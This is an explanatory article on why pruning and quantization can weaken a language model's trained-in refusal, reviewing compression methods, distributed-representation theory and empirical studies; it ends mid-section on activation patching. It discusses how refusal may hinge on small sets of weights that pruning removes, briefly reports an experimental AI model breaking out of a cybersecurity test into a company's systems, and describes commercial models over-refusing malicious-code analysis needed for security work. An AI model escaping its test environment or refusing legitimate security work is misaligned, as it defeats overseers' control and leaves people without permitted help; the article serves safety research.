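# Why compression can weaken a language model's safety training: how refusal is spread across its parameters

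## What do safety training and compression each do to a model's weights?

A large language model predicts text by multiplying its input by billions of learned numbers, called weights or parameters. Safety training adjusts these weights so that the model refuses harmful requests. Compression then makes the model smaller or faster by deleting some weights or storing them less precisely. Because compression changes the same weights that safety training adjusted, it can make the model refuse less often.

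### Weights, neurons and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. It passes these lists through a stack of transformer blocks, usually a few dozen, and uses the last token's list to assign a probability to every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, change with the input, while its weights stay fixed once training ends.

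Each block has two main parts, an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and adds in a mixture of their contents, so a pronoun can pick up information from the noun it stands for. The MLP layer works on one token at a time and holds most of the block's neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function, so its output depends on a whole row of weights. Some papers instead use "neuron" to mean a single weight.

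Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has about 7 billion weights and 32 blocks. Each block contains about 67 million attention weights and 135 million MLP weights, and each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons.

### How safety training changes the weights

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of writing, including instructions for causing harm. Developers do safety training afterwards, usually mixed with training that teaches the model to follow instructions.

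One part of safety training uses supervised examples. People or another model write suitable answers to a set of requests, with refusals for the harmful ones. For each refusal, the training software measures how probable the model makes it, works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would make it more probable, and shifts the weights slightly in that direction. It repeats this over thousands of examples.

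Another part of safety training uses human preferences. The model writes several answers to the same request, and raters choose the one they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then adjusts the language model's weights towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes human feedback as the main way to make models helpful and harmless, and groups it with the safeguards that are "baked into the model parameters".

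All of these methods make small changes to the model's existing weights instead of adding a separate safety module. If θ₀ is the list of weights before safety training and θ₁ is the list afterwards, then θ₁ = θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is the list of changes and all three lists have the same length. Compression software starts from a file that contains only θ₁, which doesn't record how much of each weight came from pretraining and how much from safety training.

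The share of weights that change depends on the kind of training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models from before and after each stage, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Supervised training changed about 85 to 94 percent of the weights. Preference learning and reinforcement learning changed far fewer, between 4 and about 32 percent across ten models. For example, preference learning with DPO changed about 19 percent of the weights in the 8-billion-weight version of Tülu 3 and about 5 percent in the 70-billion-weight version, which is still more than 3 billion weights.

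These changes were spread at similar rates across nearly every weight matrix in every layer, except for the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training while updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and got an almost identical model. Several of the ten models were learning mathematics at this stage, so the percentages describe this type of training in general more than refusal in particular. They also don't show how many of the changed weights refusal depends on, since a weight can change without mattering much to any one behaviour.

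*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) concluded that preference training strengthens consistent patterns of behaviour but can leave conditional or weakly reinforced ones fragile. Refusal is conditional because the model should refuse some requests and answer the rest.

### Trained-in restraint and external filters

Many commercial AI services also have an external filter, a separate program that checks the user's prompt before it reaches the model or the model's answer before it reaches the user. The filter is often a smaller neural network called a classifier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as the learned program itself and an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as content filters.

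*Beyond Training* (2026) lists several safeguards. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its own servers that can stop a response. Google's Vertex AI platform has adjustable filters for hate speech, dangerous content, harassment and sexually explicit material. OpenAI gives developers a framework for checking inputs and outputs, but they must write the rules themselves.

Compressing the language model doesn't change an external filter, because the filter has its own weights or rules. A company could therefore compress its chat model, lose some of the trained-in refusal, and still block many harmful answers with the filter. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home gets the model without the surrounding system. They can add a filter, such as the one described in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which has downloadable weights and classifies incoming prompts. But they don't have to,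 and filters need extra computing power, which people running compressed models are often short of. The refusal trained into the model's weights may therefore be the only safeguard in use.

### Pruning

Pruning sets weights to zero or deletes whole parts of the network. A pruning method gives each weight or part an importance score and removes the ones with the lowest scores until it reaches a target. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. At 50 percent sparsity, a model with 7 billion weights has 3.5 billion zeros.

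Unstructured pruning removes individual weights from anywhere in the model's matrices. It tends to do the least damage for a given number of removed weights, but ordinary software still stores the zeros left in their place and multiplies by them, so the pruned model may be no smaller in memory and no faster. A common compromise is 2:4 pruning, which removes two weights from every group of four. Recent Nvidia chips can take advantage of that regular pattern.

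Structured pruning deletes complete units, such as neurons, layers or attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). Deleting a neuron removes its row of input weights and the weights that carry its output onward, so the matrices shrink and the model runs faster on any hardware. Structured pruning usually causes a larger loss of accuracy, because deleting a unit also removes its useful weights.

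Layer skipping leaves out entire layers or blocks. Each block adds its result to a token's running list of numbers rather than replacing the list, so software can bypass a block and pass the list straight to the next one. Skipping 8 of the 32 blocks in Llama 2 7B would remove about 1.6 billion weights from the calculation.

### Quantization

Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one with fewer bits. Developers usually release models with 16 bits per weight. Since 8 bits make one byte, the memory for a model with 7 billion weights is easy to work out:

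- at 16 bits, 7 billion × 2 bytes = 14 GB
- at 8 bits, 7 billion × 1 byte = 7 GB
- at 4 bits, 7 billion × 0.5 bytes = 3.5 GB

A weight stored in eight bits can take 256 values, compared with 16 in four bits and 8 in three. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, moves each weight to the closest allowed value. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains how this works in llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. In its basic 4-bit format, llama.cpp divides the weights into blocks of 32 and chooses a scale s for each block. It stores each weight w as the whole number q = round(w/s), where q lies between −8 and 7, and uses s × q in place of w when the model runs.

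Suppose s, the gap between neighbouring allowed values, is 0.01. A weight of 0.034 gives w/s = 3.4, which rounds to 3, so the model uses 0.03. A weight of 0.004 rounds to 0, which has the same effect as pruning it. The gap is about 2a/(2ᵇ − 1), where a is the largest absolute weight in the block and b is the number of bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 makes it 17 times wider. As a rule of thumb, each bit removed quadruples the average squared rounding error.

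More careful methods run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find out which weights matter most. GPTQ rounds a matrix a few weights at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the error so far. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) rescales weights that multiply large activations before rounding them, so that they lose less precision.

GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, supports quantization schemes from about 2 to 8 bits per weight. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits, the K marks a newer design that groups weights into larger blocks of 256 with several scales each, and the M stands for the medium-sized variant. Calibration is optional. When it is used, llama.cpp first builds an "importance matrix" of activation statistics and uses it to choose better scales.

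That choice can decide whether a model works at all. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) tested 305 files from the library of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, and found seven that could solve almost no programming tasks. All seven were low-bit versions of models with 4 billion weights or fewer. For one of them, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, Patodiya rebuilt the files from the original weights at the same bit levels and changed only the calibration. At three levels, the score rose from 0 to between 76 and 113 out of 164 tasks. A smaller model from the same family worked without calibration, so we can't predict the damage from the bit level or the method alone.

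Distillation, another common way to get a smaller model, trains a new model to imitate a larger one, so the argument about damage to existing weights doesn't apply to it.

### Who compresses models, and why

Companies that serve models to the public compress them to cut costs and answer faster. Individuals often need compression to run a model at all. For example, compressing 14 GB of weights to 3.5 GB lets them fit on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people run models on their own machines partly to keep sensitive data off other companies' servers. They also do it partly because they can adapt a downloaded model to their own needs.

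They can do this only with open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. In September 2026, Hall reported in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese-built and open-weight.

Quantized copies make up a growing share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Among the most popular models of all types, quantized models' share of downloads rose from 1.1 percent in 2023 to 3.8 percent in 2024 and 12.2 percent in 2025. Such figures are somewhat approximate because Hugging Face has no single label for quantized models. *Learning From the Best* (2026), for example, had to identify them by searching names and tags for terms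 such as "gguf" and "4bit".

The people who compress a model often had no part in its safety training. Longpre and colleagues describe new intermediaries who repackage and quantize other developers' models, and Patodiya notes that registry operators or volunteers make the GGUF files that most local users download. None of the registries Patodiya examined documented testing whether their files worked. Users therefore have little reason to assume that anyone has checked whether a compressed copy still refuses what the original refused.

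### How researchers measure refusal and general ability

Researchers measure refusal by giving a model a fixed list of harmful requests and sorting its answers, either by searching for stock refusal phrases or by using another model to classify them. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. The harmful compliance rate is the share it fulfils. Many papers call this second measure the attack success rate, even when nobody is trying to trick the model.

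The refusal rate and the harmful compliance rate need not add up to 100 percent. If a model receives 100 harmful requests, declines 80, fulfils 15 and answers 5 with nonsense, its refusal rate is 80 percent and its harmful compliance rate is 15 percent. This matters particularly for compressed models. The broken files in Patodiya's study produced useless text at normal speed, without crashing or refusing. A model in that state would have a very low refusal rate but would be little help to anyone who wanted to do harm.

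Researchers therefore also check general ability, often with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a sample of ordinary text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. For a text of N tokens, it is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 7 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

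Kurt measured perplexity for 13 quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with the average score on five tests of mathematics, common sense, instruction following, knowledge and truthfulness. Some of the results:

| Format | File size | Average test score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 7.32 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 7.33 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 GB | 69.9 | 7.43 |
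| Q4_K_M | 4.9 GB | 69.2 | 7.56 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 8.96 |

The 4-bit file is larger than a quarter of the original because it also stores the scales and keeps some weights at higher precision. Compression to about 4 bits barely worsens these scores, but none of the five tests counts refusals, and perplexity can miss changes in particular skills. Three of Kurt's 5-bit versions had the same perplexity of 7.43, yet their scores on a test of school mathematics ranged from 75.7 to 79.1. Kurt notes that perplexity does not fully capture safety-relevant behaviour either.

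A last measure is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model wrongly declines. Studies of compression need to track it because a damaged model that declined every request would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless. A question about how to "kill" a frozen program is a typical trigger. Over-refusal can also hamper security work. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. According to Hall, the commercial American models that Hugging Face first turned to refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the company used a Chinese open-weight model for its investigation. Hall attributes the refusals to safety restrictions, which may have been trained in, external or both.

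## What is the argument, and does spread-out encoding imply fragility?

The argument that compression weakens a model's safety training has four steps:

1. Safety training spreads restraint across a large number of weights.
2. Heavy compression removes or distorts a large number of weights.
3. Some of these weights are critical for filtering out harmful or hateful content.
4. The compressed model therefore filters less reliably, perhaps before its general abilities noticeably decline.

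A compressed model that no longer refuses harmful requests but still writes fluently and passes ordinary tests would seem to be working normally. If it had lost its grammar too, most users would notice the damage and delete the file.

Compression changes many weights by definition, and Mukherjee and colleagues' measurements suggest that safety training does too. But it is hard to argue both that restraint depends on many weights and that some of them are critical. If millions of weights each contribute a little, the model can lose any one of them without harm, whereas if a few are critical, restraint depends on far fewer weights than the argument assumes.

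The argument has two versions. In the diffuse version, refusal comes from small contributions by very many weights, and compression damages so many of them that the total falls too low to produce a refusal. In the concentrated version, refusal depends on a small set of weights, and compression damages those weights.

*A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) disputes diffuse encoding, which it describes as a prevailing assumption behind current safety training. Much recent writing on compression assumes instead that safety is concentrated in a small set of weights. According to *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security on local devices, safety makes up a tiny part of a model's training compared with general language, so pruning methods score the weights that carry it as unimportant. Deleting these small, specialized weights breaks the safety mechanism,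 but the model can still write coherent text. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) raises a similar concern about several standard pruning methods.

Estimates of the size of this critical set vary. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) put it at about 3 percent of weights, while *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) cites later work for a figure below 1 percent. *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explicitly attributes fragility to concentration. It contrasts the thin layer on which refusal depends with a "robust, distributed defense". On that view, spreading refusal more widely would make it sturdier, the opposite of what the diffuse version suggests.

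### Distributed representations and graceful degradation

The idea of diffuse encoding is much older than language models. In the 1980s, researchers known as connectionists tried to explain mental abilities with networks of simple units joined by weighted connections. In *Distributed Representations* (1986), Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart compared two ways for such a network to represent things. A local representation uses one unit for each thing, while a distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units, each of which helps represent many things.

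Hinton and colleagues proposed storing a new item by changing a very large number of weights very slightly, so that the network keeps what it has already stored. The changes all favour the new item, so their effects on it add up, while their effects on unrelated items mostly cancel out.

The researchers tested the idea on a network that linked 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings. It had 30 units for letters, 20 intermediate units and 30 units for features of meaning. After long training, it produced the right meaning 99.9 percent of the time. When they removed one intermediate unit, the network typically made slightly more mistakes on several words instead of losing one word completely. With a unit missing, it made 140 errors in 10,000 tests, and 83 of those errors were the exact meaning of another word.

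Accuracy fell much further, from 99.3 to 64.3 percent, when the researchers added random noise to all the connections of every intermediate unit. The two kinds of damage differed in size as well as in spread, so the comparison was not matched. Still, heavy compression resembles the noise more than the missing unit, because it affects a large share of the weights at once. The noisy network also relearned its words much faster than it had first learned them, and it partly recovered words left out of the retraining.

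Connectionists call this gradual loss of function graceful degradation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* contrasts it with the catastrophic failure that lost circuitry typically causes in a conventional computer. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, an online introduction to these networks, states that more interference causes more degradation.

The term can also mean coping with faulty input. McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, in *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, used it for a network that could still pick out the right person from a partly wrong description. Berkeley (1997), in *Some Myths of Connectionism*, used it the same way and listed resistance to damage as a separate property. He warned that neither property shows connectionist systems to be better than others in general. Only resistance to damage is relevant to compression, and a network that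 handles misspelled prompts well may still perform poorly when weights are missing.

Graceful degradation counts against the claim that diffuse encoding makes refusal fragile. If refusal works like the words in the 1986 network, scattered damage should weaken it only slightly. Hinton and colleagues also pointed out that a network can have separate modules for different jobs and use distributed representations inside each module. Refusal could likewise depend on a few layers and still draw on very many weights within them.

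### Evidence from image classifiers

The idea that compression can damage some abilities while average scores stay about the same comes partly from research on image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained networks on three sets of images, including ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. They pruned the networks during training, gradually removing the smallest weights until between 30 and 90 percent were gone. They trained 30 networks at each level to separate the effects of pruning from chance differences between training runs. They also quantized finished networks from 32 bits to 16 or 8.

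For each class, the researchers tested whether accuracy had changed by a different amount from the network's overall accuracy. They also counted the images whose most common label among the 30 compressed networks differed from the most common label among the 30 originals. Some of the results for ImageNet:

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Classes significantly out of step | Images with a changed label |
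|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, fixed-point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 50 percent sparsity, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but accuracy on 170 classes changed differently from the average. Some of these classes did better than average, though the losses were much larger than the gains.

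The smallest counts are weak evidence, because a significance threshold of 5 percent would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance, close to the 58 for 16-bit storage and the 68 for 30 percent pruning. Storing weights in 16 bits barely changes a network, but the label still changed on 2,019 images, so much of the disagreement at low sparsity probably comes from differences between training runs. The results at 70 and 90 percent sparsity are well above this background. Eight-bit quantization did less uneven damage than heavy pruning, but the researchers didn't test the 4-bit and lower formats that people now use for language models.

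The affected images tended to be hard to classify. Uncompressed networks classified about 40 percent of them correctly, compared with 77 percent of all test images. In a separate study, 85 people described a sample of 1,230 images without knowing which had been affected by pruning. They judged that 44 percent of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9 percent of the others.

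Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, tested whether such damage falls on under-represented groups. They trained networks to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph had blond hair. Blond women made up 14 percent of the training images and blond men only 0.85 percent. At 95 percent sparsity, overall accuracy fell from 94.73 to 93.39 percent. The false-positive rate, the share of non-blond people labelled blond, rose by a relative 49.54 percent for men and 6.32 percent for women. Hooker and colleagues concluded that compression preserves overall performance by sacrificing performance on rare features.

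In absolute terms, though, the men's false-positive rate rose only from 0.93 to about 1.39 percent. Compression increased the opposite error, labelling a blond person as non-blond, more for women (from 19 to about 27 percent) than for men (from 63 to about 68 percent).

*Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), which studied the same photographs, used fairly long training runs because they gave both higher accuracy and lower bias. This also suggests that part of the uneven damage may depend on how thoroughly a network has trained.

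Refusal might resemble a rare class of image, since harmful requests make up a small part of a language model's training data. The comparison is loose because Hooker and colleagues pruned their networks during training, which let the remaining weights adjust, whereas people usually prune a language model after training. Their results support the claim that compression can damage some abilities while average performance stays steady, but they don't show whether the lost abilities had been spread across many parameters or concentrated in a few.

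### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how refusal spread across many weights can withstand pruning up to a point and then fail suddenly. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the weights supporting refusal contribute a total score of 10 and the model refuses a harmful request whenever the score is at least 6. Pruning removes each weight independently with probability p.

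In the concentrated case, ten weights contribute 1 each. The model stops refusing if it loses five or more of them, which happens with probability

Σ C(10, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to k = 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k weights out of ten.

In the diffuse case, 10,000 weights contribute 0.001 each. The average score after pruning is 10 × (1 − p), as before, but it varies much less because so many weights contribute. At 30 percent removal, the average is 7 and the standard deviation is only about 0.05, so a score below 6 is practically impossible. The chance that refusal fails is:

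| Share of weights removed | Ten weights worth 1 each | 10,000 weights worth 0.001 each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 30% | 15% | almost 0% |
| 40% | 37% | about 50% |
| 50% | 62% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 83% | almost 100% |

With 10,000 weights, the chance of failure rises from about 2 percent to 98 percent as the share of weights removed goes from 39 to 41 percent. Diffuse encoding should therefore produce a sharp threshold. With ten weights, the outcome depends largely on luck, and two copies of the same model pruned by the same amount may behave differently.

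The score still degrades gracefully, from 10 to 7 to 5. Refusal changes suddenly because it is a yes-or-no decision based on that score. In a real test, refusals wouldn't all fail at the same point, since a model may refuse an obvious request for a weapon by a wide margin and a borderline request only narrowly. As the score fell, borderline refusals would fail first.

The size of the margin matters as much as the spread. If refusal needed a score of 9.5 instead of 6, the diffuse version would fail after losing just over 5 percent of its weights. Safety training that left refusal barely above its threshold would be fragile no matter how many weights contributed.

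Diffuse encoding usually helps against quantization too. If rounding shifts each of the 10,000 weights by about 0.0003 in a random direction, the errors mostly cancel and change the total score by only about 0.03. Errors in the same direction would add up. For example, if the allowed values were 0.01 apart, every weight of 0.001 would round to zero and the score would fall to zero. In a real model, each safety-related change is added to an existing weight, so rounding would erase some changes and exaggerate others.

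### When removal is selective

The calculation assumes that pruning picks weights at random, but real methods go by importance scores. That changes the outcome for both versions.

If refusal in a model with 7 billion weights depends on 3 percent of them, or 210 million, pruning to 50 percent sparsity removes nearly 17 times that many. A method that ranks all the safety-critical weights lowest will have deleted them by 3 percent sparsity, while one that ranks them highest will keep them all until 97 percent. What happens to refusal therefore depends on the ranking and hardly at all on chance.

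Pruning 30 percent of the model's weights at random would remove almost exactly 30 percent of the 210 million in this set, much as in the example with 10,000 weights. Luck would play a large part only if refusal depended on a handful of weights or neurons. The 3 percent estimate is worrying mainly if compression disproportionately affects the weights in that set.

Selective removal also changes the sparsity at which diffusely encoded refusal fails. Suppose pruning removes refusal weights at r times the average rate. In the example, refusal fails when the model has lost 40 percent of those weights, which happens at an overall sparsity of 40/r percent. This threshold is 20 percent if r is 2 and 80 percent if r is one half. Refusal could therefore fail well before other abilities even if it drew on weights throughout the network, but only if pruning methods score refusal weights too low, perhaps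 because those weights are small or because the calibration data contains few harmful requests.

### What each version predicts

General abilities can also fall suddenly once compression passes a threshold, so a sudden fall in refusal may be part of a wider collapse. *Beyond Single-Dimensional Compression* (2026) reduced both the weights and the tokens that language models process. Scores on language-understanding tasks fell by about 10 percent as sparsity rose to 30 percent, then by 25 percent between 30 and 60 percent sparsity. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025), pruning a reasoning model from 40 to 50 percent sparsity cut its score on a mathematics competition by more than half. Quantizing a larger model from 2.51 to 1.58 bits per weight produced a steady decline with no clear collapse. A study has to show refusal falling while general ability scores remain stable to support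 the argument's claim that refusal fails early.

A sharp threshold doesn't prove diffuse encoding either. *Breaking the Compression Barrier* (2026) found that image networks kept most of their accuracy over a wide range of sparsity and then collapsed. As one network crossed its threshold between 64 and 71 percent sparsity, most of the additional structural changes fell in two types of module. The study attributes the collapse to a few critical components, not to damage spread evenly across the network.

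Several tests together can separate the two versions better than the shape of a single curve:

| Test | If refusal is diffuse | If refusal is concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Prune weights at random, several times | Refusal fails at nearly the same sparsity each time | Results vary if a handful of units matter, but not if the critical set is large |
| Change the pruning method or calibration data, keeping sparsity the same | The threshold shifts if the new ranking removes more or fewer refusal weights | Refusal may change greatly, depending on whether the critical set survives |
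| Look for safety-critical weights | No small set accounts for most of refusal | A small set accounts for most of it |
| Protect a small set of weights during compression | Refusal improves little | Refusal largely survives |
| Retrain the model to spread refusal more widely | Refusal gains little sturdiness | Refusal becomes sturdier |

On the last of these tests, *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) found that models retrained to rely less on a small set of neurons were substantially harder to weaken by deliberate pruning. This supports the concentrated version, although ordinary compression doesn't target refusal.

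Both versions can also be partly right. If refusal relies on very many weights within a few layers, random weight pruning should produce a sharp threshold, while the effect of skipping whole layers should depend heavily on which layers are skipped.

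## Does removing weights or layers make models refuse less?

Heavy pruning usually makes models refuse harmful requests less often. At the highest sparsities tested, much of this drop comes from models that can no longer write sensible text. Light pruning has sometimes made models refuse more. Many pruning studies measure toxicity or stereotyping instead of refusal, so they offer only indirect evidence on whether pruning weakens refusal.

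Three pruning methods appear in most of this work. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also uses calibration data and gives each weight the score

S = |w| × ‖x‖,

where w is the weight and ‖x‖ is the overall size (norm) of the activations it multiplies while the model reads the calibration text. A weight of 0.02 whose inputs have a norm of 50 scores 1.0, so Wanda keeps it in preference to a weight of 0.1 whose inputs have a norm of 5, which scores 0.5. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same neuron, so at 50 percent sparsity every neuron loses half of its input weights. SparseGPT, the third method, adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes.

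### Early comparisons with quantization

Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*, compressed three models with 13 billion weights: Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, another chat model. They used 2:4 pruning and 8-bit quantization, both of which they counted as 50 percent compression. They then scored the models from 0 to 100 on general knowledge and on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Quantization lowered no score by more than 3 points. Pruning lowered at least three of the nine scores by more than 5 points in every case. Some of the changes, where a minus sign means a worse score:

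| Model and pruning method | General knowledge | Toxicity | Stereotyping | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, magnitude | −19.2 | −31.6 | −22.3 | −40.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat, SparseGPT | −13.3 | −10.2 | −10.6 | −14.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Wanda | −17.9 | −31.7 | −5.0 | −31.8 |
| Vicuna, magnitude | −21.8 | +10.2 | +13.3 | −9.2 |
| Vicuna, SparseGPT | −15.2 | +9.3 | −29.3 | +18.2 |
| Vicuna, Wanda | −19.0 | +12.4 | −38.0 | +22.3 |

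Llama 2 Chat became more toxic, while Vicuna became less toxic. Llama 2 Chat had more restraint to lose, because its developers had used reinforcement learning from human feedback and Vicuna's had not. General knowledge fell by 13 to 22 points in both models, so these results show that 2:4 pruning does more harm than 8-bit quantization, but not that models lose restraint before other abilities.

Hong and colleagues also recorded refusal rates, but they counted any answer outside the expected set as a refusal. If the expected answers were "agree" and "disagree", a model that wrote something else only because it misunderstood the question would count as refusing.

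In Hong and colleagues' quantization tests, Llama 2 Chat at 4 bits stayed within 5 points of the original on every aspect of trustworthiness. At 3 bits with GPTQ, its toxicity score, where higher is better, fell by about 50 points, while its general knowledge score fell by only about 8. The 3-bit model answered about 80 percent of the prompts in the toxicity test, compared with 10 to 60 percent for the less compressed versions. Hong and colleagues suggest that it had lost much of its ability to follow instructions, including the standing one to avoid toxic content. Quantizing to 3 bits with AWQ didn't cause the same collapse.

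Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Perplexity*, used four pruning methods and three quantization methods to compress the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama 2 and Tülu 2 (Llama 2 with instruction training). Moderate quantization largely preserved each model's bias, toxicity and general performance, but the pruned models began to behave very differently from the originals at about 40 percent sparsity.

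The toxicity scores often fell as pruning increased. With magnitude pruning, Llama 2 13B's score dropped almost to zero because its output was no longer language and the scoring software detected nothing offensive. Bias measured with multiple-choice questions, which don't require fluent writing, stayed the same or rose under the other pruning methods.

Xu and colleagues also compared pruning a model after instruction training with pruning it before. When they pruned the 7-billion-weight Tülu 2 to 50 percent sparsity after training, toxic completions on one test stayed rare. Their share rose from 0.10 percent to as much as 0.75 percent with some pruning methods and fell slightly with others. The quality of the model's answers, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 5.93 to between 2.14 and 4.12. Models pruned before instruction training scored between 5.03 and 5.25, and no more than 0.10 percent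 of their completions were toxic.

Newer models show the same general pattern. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) found that pruning generally makes small language models less trustworthy. The loss was larger with 2:4 pruning than with 4:8 pruning, which removes four weights from every group of eight and so allows more choice in which weights to remove. The paper recommends against using pruned models where trustworthiness matters.

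von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, concluded that a compressed model can keep its performance without keeping its safety. They also found that "performance" covers abilities that suffer very differently. After Wanda removed half its weights, Llama-3.1-8B kept 84 percent of its score on knowledge tests but only 40 percent on reasoning tests. Its score on school mathematics fell from 76.8 to 19.5, while that of Qwen-2.5-7B fell only from 86.7 to 75.8. A study that compares refusal with multiple-choice knowledge alone could therefore make refusal look unusually fragile when reasoning has suffered just as much.

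### Lost refusal and lost coherence

A pruned model may stop refusing because pruning weakened its safety training, or only because it can no longer write coherent text, like the broken models in Patodiya's study.

Many tests confuse damage to a model's refusals with damage to its ability to write coherently. A program that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" will count a garbled apology as a refusal, which makes a broken model look safe. If a test instead counts everything except a proper refusal as harmful, the same model will look dangerous.

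Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) counted broken refusals separately in *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*. They tested LLaVA-v1.6-13B, a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. In such a model, an image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, a small projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

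The researchers wrote 420 harmful inputs in 38 categories and paired each with a harmless version. In 226 pairs, only the text differed. In 150, the picture differed and the text was neutral, such as a request to describe the scene. The other 44 harmful inputs had harmful text inside the picture.

They pruned the model with Wanda at four levels and also quantized it to 4 bits. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it made sense. Coherent refusals counted as genuine, incoherent refusals as failures and everything else as compliance. The last column below adds the two kinds of refusal together:

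| Compression | Genuine refusals | Incoherent refusals | Compliance | All refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% | 39.0% |
| 10% pruned | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| 20% pruned | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% | 37.7% |
| 30% pruned | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% | 35.5% |
| 50% pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% | 44.0% |
| 4-bit | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% | 35.8% |

Up to 30 percent sparsity, the results fit the argument fairly well. Genuine refusals fell by 7.3 percentage points, or about 31 of the 420 inputs, while few answers were incoherent. Compliance rose by 3.4 points, so roughly half of the lost refusals became compliance and the rest became broken refusals.

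At 50 percent sparsity, genuine refusals fell by 17 points from the original model, but compliance also fell, by almost 5 points. The main change was that 22 percent of the outputs no longer made sense. If the researchers had counted every refusal, coherent or not, the refusal rate would have risen from 39 to 44 percent, and the pruned model would have looked safer than the original. If they had counted everything except a genuine refusal as harmful, the harmful share would have risen from 61 to 78 percent.

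Quantization to 4 bits preserved more genuine refusals than 30 percent pruning, even though it saves far more memory. It still lowered the rate of genuine refusals by about 5 points, while compliance rose by about 3 points and incoherent refusals by about 2.

The original model refused only 39 percent of the inputs, partly because 150 of them paired a harmful picture with neutral text. The model usually described the picture in these inputs instead of refusing. If it refused none of them, it refused about 61 percent of the other 270. The judge counted the descriptions as compliance, so the compliance figures overstate how often the model gave harmful help. They may also include incoherent answers that didn't resemble refusals.

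Elluru and colleagues measured general ability on a smaller model, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, and compressed only its image encoder and projector. Pruning those parts to 50 percent sparsity lowered accuracy on three question-answering tests by about 6 to 8 points. These scores can't show whether the 13-billion-weight model lost refusals faster than it lost other abilities. The best evidence is that the larger model still wrote coherently at 30 percent sparsity, despite losing almost a fifth of its genuine refusals.

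### Pruning the components most involved in refusal

Elluru and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that produce refusal, using a method called activation patching. They saved the model's activations on a harmless input, then ran the matching harmful input and replaced the activations of one component at a time with the saved ones. They measured how each replacement changed the balance between refusal words such as "Sorry" and compliance words such as "Sure".

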